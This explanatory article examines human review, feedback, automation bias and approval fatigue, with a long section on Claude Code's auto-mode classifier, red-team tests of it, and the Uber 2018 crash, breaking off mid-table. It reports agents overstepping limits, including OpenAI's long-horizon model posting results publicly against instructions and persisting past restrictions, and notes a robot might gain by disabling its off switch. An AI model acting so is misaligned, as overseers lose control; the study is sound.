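# Human review and continual human feedback as safeguards for autonomous systems, and the burdens they place on people

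## What human review and human feedback are meant to do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing every step, such as a car that steers itself, an assistant that writes and runs code, or software that scores insurance claims. Organisations that use such systems usually keep people involved in one of two ways. One is review, in which a person approves the system's actions beforehand or watches and steps in. The other is feedback, in which people's corrections and ratings are used to change how the system behaves. Both practices predate modern AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses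 serve as training material.

Human review and human feedback both aim to keep a system aligned, meaning that it does what the people it acts for want, both in familiar situations and in ones its designers never tried. This definition can cause problems because the people a system acts for are often not the people it makes decisions about. For example, an insurer's software acts for the insurer, but its decisions affect the claimant.

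Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when the risks call for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person's presence alone doesn't show that oversight works, because people miss errors and also introduce them when they overrule a system that was right.

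### In the loop and on the loop

Writers have used "in the loop" for everything from labelling training images to holding a theoretical power to overrule a hiring algorithm. Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop when an action or decision cannot take effect until that person has contributed to it or approved it. Baum and Laux call this contribution constitutive. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. They call this contribution corrective, because it comes from outside a process that would otherwise have run to its end.

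A reviewer is the person who approves, rejects, monitors or overrides what a system does. If the reviewer does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep, a system with a reviewer in the loop stops, while one with a reviewer on the loop keeps working, even if it is making errors. An influential older scale of automation levels places these two arrangements next to each other. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see the human's role as changing in kind between those levels, from a gate to a switch. A checkpoint is such a gate, a point at which a system must stop until a reviewer decides.

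One person can hold several of these roles at once. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car prompts its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person might have set its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a further, "anticipatory" form of control.

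Being in or on the loop does not determine how useful a person's oversight is. A mandatory sign-off puts a human in the loop even if that person signs mechanically, and Baum and Laux argue that a prepared person on the loop can protect people better than someone who clicks "approve" on everything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, which uses tools from the theory of computation, distinguishes three set-ups inside the loop: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of a process, and extended interaction between person and machine. It finds that their safety and legal status vary greatly.

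### Stopping an act and changing a system

Review in the narrow sense stops or alters a single act, while feedback changes what the system does later. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient, and a system designer who notices across many cases that a model's performance has drifted and retrains it. The time between a decision and its check is a poor guide to which of the two is happening. A reviewer can still stop any of a day's decisions if the office holds them overnight to be checked before they go out, but reading the log a minute after a decision has taken effect can only improve future ones.

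In one university statistics course, tutors could give feedback on an AI learning assistant but could not stop its answers from reaching students. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months as they read logs of the assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week. By the time a tutor spotted a bad explanation, a student had already read it, so the comment could only help by improving what the assistant later told other students.

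In continual refinement, the system acts, people respond, developers change the system based on their responses, and the cycle repeats. Its best-known form in chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a measure learned from people's judgements.

A single click can serve as both review and feedback. When a reviewer rejects a proposed action, the action does not happen, and the developer may keep the rejection as training data. This is efficient, but it also lets mistakes spread. A careless approval lets one bad action through, and if the developer trains on that approval, the system can repeat the mistake in actions that no reviewer sees. Mitchell and colleagues warn of such a loop, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

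### When a checkpoint pays

Whether a checkpoint is worth having depends on six quantities. A share *p* of actions would do harm, and each harmful action that goes ahead causes a loss *L*. The reviewer catches a share *d* of the harmful actions (the detection rate) and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. Each review costs *c*, and each wrongful refusal costs *r*.

Without review, the average loss per action is *pL*. With review, harmful actions still get through and cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average, every action costs *c* to look at, and mistaken refusals add (1 − *p*)*fr*. Setting the two totals against each other, review pays on average when

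*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fr*

The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what it costs to run.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmful action costs 10,000, a review costs 0.50 and a mistaken refusal costs 20, and that the reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good actions. The right side comes to about 0.90 per action, whatever the system's error rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the expected loss without review is 10 per action, so review breaks even if the reviewer catches only 9% of harmful actions. The share the reviewer must catch rises quickly as harmful actions become rarer.

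| Harmful actions | Expected loss per action without review | Detection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.00 | 9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2.00 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.50 | none is enough |

At one in 20,000, even a reviewer who never missed anything would cost more than the harm prevented.

The value of a human checkpoint depends heavily on where it is placed, and one way to improve it is to review fewer actions. Suppose an automatic filter flags 2% of actions, including 80% of the harmful ones. Harmful actions are then 40 times as common among the flagged actions as among all actions (one in 500 rather than one in 20,000), and the break-even detection rate for a reviewer who sees only flagged actions falls to about 4.5%. However, reviewers never see the other fifth of the harmful actions.

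Feedback, by contrast, lowers *p*. If corrections reduce harmful actions from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, a checkpoint that was clearly worthwhile no longer justifies its burden, and on these numbers it makes sense to remove it. That conclusion depends on a reliable estimate of *p*, though, which often comes from reviewers' findings. The calculation also uses averages, so someone facing a loss they could never recover from might reasonably keep review well past the break-even point.

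The inequality also adds together burdens that fall on different people. The reviewer spends the time counted in *c*, or an employer pays for it. The loss *L* may fall on a patient or a pedestrian who had no say in the use of the system, and *r* on a customer with a legitimate request. If the company running the system in the one-in-1,000 case pays for the reviews and bears a tenth of the losses but none of the harm from mistaken refusals, it breaks even only when reviewers catch 50% of harmful actions. Everyone taken together breaks even at 9%. When reviewers catch between 9% and 50%, review is worth having overall, but the company has no financial reason to provide it.

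### Why an unsure system gains by deferring

These safeguards assume that the system lets people stop it. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a rational machine would not disable its off switch.

Their model has two players, a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but does not know exactly what the action is worth to the human, a value called *U*.

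If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision. The human allows good actions and blocks bad ones, which are then worth 0, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where *U* is the action's value. The robot's best alternative is worth max(E[*U*], 0), which is never larger. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The same reasoning shows that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker.

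In an invented example, a system is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a human who never errs has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. If the human instead errs 40% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, good actions get through with probability 0.6 × 0.6, which adds 3.6, and bad ones with probability 0.4 × 0.4, which subtracts 1.6. Deferring then has an expected value of 2, the same as acting without asking.

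When an action would do as much good if right as harm if wrong, and is more likely to be right, a robot benefits from deferring to a human only if the human errs less often than the action would turn out bad. A robot that is 95% sure of its action benefits only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler cannot judge.

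The paper also gives a general formula. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π* is the human's probability of allowing the action, and *π*′ measures how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, a rough gauge of good judgement. *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Δ increases with the robot's uncertainty and the human's discernment, and decreases when the robot has a strong prior opinion that the human often overrules. This part of the model assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, a more favourable assumption than a constant 40% error rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and pattern of human error, and shows that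 the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

It is unclear how far this applies to real systems. The game assumes a robot whose goal is the human's benefit, and building one is most of the difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that a robot is less useful if it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so designers cannot just make it as unsure as possible. They acknowledge that their model is limited because the robot can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs, and decide for itself.

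### Automation bias

The checkpoint sum and the off-switch game both depend on how often the human is wrong, and both treat that rate as fixed, but in practice the machine affects it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. People stop looking for information because the machine appears to be doing it for them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring algorithms, quotes a formal definition from earlier work by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking".

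Researchers distinguish two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simplified flight simulation, eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map and responding to 100 events. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

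The aid failed to flag six real events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, a detection rate of about 59%, while students working without it missed 0.18, a rate of 97%. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. Students afterwards estimated the aid's reliability at around 82%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith in it does not seem to explain these errors.

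These were students earning course credit in a simulator, with no risk of a real crash. Evidence from medicine is similar. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a recent language model showed the same bias in their diagnoses. But Skitka's aided group also got more events right overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided group. The aid helped on most events but did damage on the few where it failed, which are the ones a reviewer is meant to catch.

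Skitka's students resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions. If reviewers at the invented checkpoint above caught harmful actions at that rate, review would still be worthwhile when one action in 1,000 is harmful, but not when one in 5,000 is. The results may well be worse, because the detection rate does not stay constant as a system improves. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and near the end of a shift. A long run of requests that should all be approved can also cause approval fatigue, a decline in attention to each new request.

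### The irony of automation

Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, using chemical plants, power stations and flight decks as examples. Designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate, which includes noticing when the automation has failed and taking over. As the control system becomes more advanced, more may depend on the operator, who gets less and less preparation for the job.

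Bainbridge's argument rests on fairly ordinary facts about people. Manual skills decay without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may be a novice when they have to take over, usually because of a fault that requires more skill than average. Losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine is called deskilling. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge also cites studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

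If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right, the operator has what she calls "an impossible task", however hard they try.

Bainbridge suggested remedies, including alarms, a period of hands-on control in every shift, and practice on simulators. Each has limits. For example, a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and someone still has to notice when an alarm breaks. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

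Her operators were mostly on the loop. A reviewer at a checkpoint acts on every case, which should help, but if 999 requests in 1,000 are fine, approving without reading is nearly always the right answer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the irony now applies to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, but they describe the evidence for that as still emerging. All of this counts against treating the person left watching as a second full safeguard. It is not a case against automation, and Skitka's aided students did better overall.

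### Who carries the burden

Reviewers give time and attention to work that Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible". They may also take the blame when things go wrong. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they had little control over fails. Some reviewers never agreed to the job. Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight of AI agents falls almost entirely on users, who wanted a task done and now have to supervise it.

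The people affected are those a decision is about, such as patients, claimants, job applicants and pedestrians. They suffer when a reviewer misses a harm or wrongly imposes a delay or refusal, and they can rarely tell whether the reviewer looked closely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that automation bias has already harmed bystanders as well as users, in cases ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

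People who supply feedback are harder to notice, because much of what they do doesn't look like work. They include users who rate a chatbot's answer, people paid to compare outputs, and anyone whose corrections a company collects. The eight statistics tutors both reviewed and gave feedback. They most disliked the repetition, their distance from the students, and not being able to tell whether their comments changed anything. Faas and colleagues redesigned the interface, which made the work more varied and sociable, but the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers concluded that no interface could remove this doubt as long as tutors couldn't see how their corrections changed the assistant or helped the students.

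## Coding agents that ask permission before acting

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software for a developer. It reads and edits files, runs commands, installs other people's code and sends its work to shared servers. Nearly all of this is harmless, but one wrong command can wipe a company's database or publish its passwords, and the damage may not show in the code the developer later checks.

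Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally dealt with this risk by asking users to approve almost everything it did. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the old default, under which the agent needed approval for every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). It displayed what it was about to do and waited for the user to approve or refuse.

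Users can take as long as they like over each decision, but they feel pressure from the number of requests, which can reach hundreds a day, and from their own wish to finish the task. The prompts also show less than a reviewer needs. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, note that Claude Code shows the changed lines when the agent edits a file, but when it runs a command it shows only the raw command text, which people without technical training usually can't judge.

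Experts also have trouble reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports about agents and files, counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a real decision. For example, a prompt may show only the name of a script, and approving it authorises whatever the script does.

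### Approval fatigue and the second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and wanted.

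Better evidence comes from what users did to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The old default was therefore much less strict in practice than it appeared.

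A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts by confining an agent to a sealed-off area, where it can work freely because it can do little harm outside. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and tasks that need the internet or the rest of the machine break its isolation.

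In March 2026 Anthropic offered another option, auto mode, as a preview that customers could switch on. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code lets through types of action that it treats as low-risk, such as reading a file, and sends all others to the classifier before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to be able to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

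The check has two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons about the same material and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass cut that to 0.4%. However, the second pass also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of real cases.

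Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user agreed to. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting versions on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

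On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, for terminal and VS Code sessions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later. For most actions, the user is now on the loop, and a machine does the review at the checkpoint.

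### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic backed the change with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. Anthropic also gave the classifier the same commands.

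The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
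|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company kept the classifier and also asked a person to approve every action, the two together would stop 943 of these commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Perhaps the commands that the classifier misjudged also looked innocent to people, but 116 cases are too few to say much about this.

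These rates can go into the checkpoint formula, which weighs the harm that review prevents against its cost. The table uses the invented costs from the earlier example and the same assumption that people wrongly refuse 2% of good actions. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, but 2% is consistent with the 3% of all prompts that users refuse. For the classifier, the table uses its measured rate of blocking harmless actions, 0.4%, and an assumed cost of 0.01 per check.

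| Check | Share of harmful actions caught | Pays if harmful actions are more common than |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Person, average | 13.6% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1 in 560 |
| Classifier alone | 89% | 1 in 99,000 |
| Person added to the classifier | 0.6% more | 1 in 64 |

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, human review is worth the reviewer's time at the start of a session but not after fifty prompts. Even if the classifier cost as much per check as a person and blocked as many good actions, it would still break even at about one harmful action in 9,900, so its advantage does not depend on low cost.

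The last row is the strongest evidence against the old arrangement, because few people would use an agent that did harm once in every 64 actions. But the threshold is lower when the stakes are higher. If a harmful action costs a million instead of 10,000, adding a person is worthwhile once more than about one action in 6,300 does harm.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Anthropic sells the product it was testing and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a bad approval would not have harmed them. A developer looking after their own company's database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Real developers could also catch three times as much as the testers did and still catch less than half of what the classifier caught.

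The 13.6% is hard to interpret because each person saw only one planted command. Most people might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a small group might catch nearly all of them and everyone else none. An employer would need to change the job in the first case and the reviewers in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because it compares different people, and Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who had got through fifty prompts may have been hastier from the start.

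The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", while many real accidents are ambiguous. In March, Anthropic had tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and it missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so this result is consistent with the 11% missed in August. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The 52 cases can't be used to measure how well people would have done, because Anthropic picked them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

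In April, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode and found much worse results, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something were of types that auto mode does not send to its classifier. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's figures because the workloads differ. The evaluation also predates the changes Anthropic made before August. Still, it suggests that the 89% would not hold for vague instructions, which people often give.

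Some of those changes came from work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably did not come only from patching known cases.

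Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Most of this resistance comes from the models themselves rather than the classifier, since only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when the classifier was not used.

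Anthropic's evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. A harmful action as serious as damage to a live system, and not explicitly requested by the user, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and developers who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier. More of their sessions would then contain serious harm, however well they reviewed the agent's actions. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

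No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human testers. The closest study, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), asked 113 participants to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of them outside the assigned task. It compared having people approve every action, having a model pass some actions and refer the rest to the person, and having people write standing rules in advance. The model referred all seven out-of-bounds actions. Yet people explicitly approved most of the overreach when asked, according to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and the standing rules blocked less of it than either alternative. Detecting overreach is much less useful if the system then asks the person to approve it. Auto mode avoids some of this problem by blocking first and asking the user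 only when the agent gets stuck.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main conclusion that constant confirmation does not make people behave safely. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He said he would put his own effort into running agents where they can't reach anything worth damaging.

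Anthropic claims less for auto mode than its headline numbers suggest. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sensible as long as such reviews are rare and the user knows that the change is high-stakes. A user who has already approved fifty-nine prompts that afternoon will probably approve a high-stakes change in the same way.

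### Where people still pay attention

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out single actions. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when changing course is still easy, and it concerns what the user wants, which is what they know best. People reject plans for being clumsy or incomplete as well as for being dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they detect danger. But it does show that the same users who approve almost every action will read and object when they are asked something they are well placed to judge.

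*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

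Developers who closely reviewed an agent's code did not necessarily review its actions as closely. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve several of the most sensitive kinds of action without close review. These findings are self-reported, so they show what people believe about their habits, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

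People supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's February 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

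Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise is automatic because someone who approves every step has little left to interrupt. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When people used Anthropic's models outside Claude Code, they oversaw 87% of the actions in simple tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

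The agent can also stop to ask for help. Claude Code paused with a question more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones. These questions are more like asking the user to approve a plan than asking to run a command, because they concern something the user has an opinion about. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted agents to check in more often: 57% when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code. Anthropic warns lawmakers against requiring approval of every agent action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. The company benefits from that conclusion, but its own tester study and Yan's experiment both support it.

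In the survey, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, most often understanding code they hadn't written. A bad approval can also harm people who never see the permission prompt. About a third of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, these developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did.

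### Overseeing and the overseer

The tester study measured a decline over a single session. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the effect over months and years is worse, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone supervising an agent has to follow its plan, tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. Because most decisions are routine, people answer out of habit and find it hard to switch to deliberate thought when an unusual request turns up. They also adopt shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

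Deskilling makes this worse, and a newcomer who learns to program with an agent may never gain the knowledge needed to catch its mistakes. Training on habitual approvals may also lead the agent to produce work that is easy to approve.

The short-run part of the argument is well supported, since both Anthropic's data and developers' reports show approval fatigue. The long-run part is less certain, because much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported or comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

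Their remedies fall into six groups. Strategic friction makes reviewers think before approving, for instance by having them record their own view before seeing the agent's. Decision design saves reviewers' attention for choices that need judgement by letting the agent act alone within set limits and by grouping related changes. Behavioural monitoring checks whether the reviewer is still reviewing. Training includes regular work without AI. Scheduling covers breaks, rotation and shared shifts. Role design means choosing reviewers who know the subject, rewarding careful work and, where possible, keeping the job away from anyone who benefits from a quick approval. A developer working alone can't meet that last condition because they both review the work and want it done.

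Auto mode fits parts of the second group, which also includes automatic checks before a person looks. The vendor's planted command in Anthropic's study belongs to the third. Mitchell and colleagues use the term canaries for such plants, which are known errors inserted into an agent's output to test whether the reviewer notices. An employer could do this regularly and send a reviewer who misses one for a break or retraining. The tests would also measure the detection rate used in the checkpoint formula, which hardly any organisation knows. They are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could easily turn the results into a performance score.

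One of the three objections they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument is stronger than the second, since experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervised, although nobody has shown that they catch more problems as a result.

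Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs help, but these don't fully solve the problem. A tired person still has to read the explanation, which may be wrong or may increase their trust for no good reason. Logs also get little use, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey recorded or audited their agents' actions at all.

The last objection is that better-trained models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet demonstrated the progress this would require, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer confident, agreeable output that discourages checking. The classifier complicates this reply a little. It hasn't made oversight unnecessary, but it leaves people very little to do about clearly dangerous commands and doesn't need them to stay alert.

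Auto mode may also leave people less prepared for the decisions that still reach them. The user hears from the agent mostly when it has been blocked repeatedly, so they face fewer but harder decisions and know less about what the agent has been doing recently. The plant operators Bainbridge described were in much the same position.

### Agents that run for hours

Both the approval prompt and the classifier look at one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, given to a small number of the company's staff, that could work on a problem for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. Some of its attempts went beyond what its users had allowed.

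In one case OpenAI had told the model to post the results of a programming benchmark only to an internal chat channel. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The harm seems to have been slight, but OpenAI could not take the information back.

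OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. A person answering permission prompts has little chance of catching this because each prompt shows only the next step. OpenAI paused access to the model, then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and made sessions easier for users to inspect. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, pauses it if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and alerts the user, who decides whether to let it continue.

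OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

OpenAI did not publish the monitor's detection rate or false alarm rate. False alarms are a concern because the first version was deliberately cautious, though OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt less. If most alerts turn out to be false, users will learn to press "continue", as they learned to press "approve". They will also need longer to decide, because a user alerted after a session has run overnight has to reconstruct hours of work to tell whether the monitor was right.

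## The safety driver in Uber's 2018 fatal crash

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and takes over if the car makes a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was doing this job for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, in a Volvo SUV running the company's experimental driving software. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

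Vasquez was on the loop, able to brake or steer at any moment. Unlike the user of a coding agent, who at least gets a permission prompt when there is something to decide, she had to notice for herself that something was wrong, and she had a few seconds to do it.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor logs and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

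| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; software labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down since about 6.0 |
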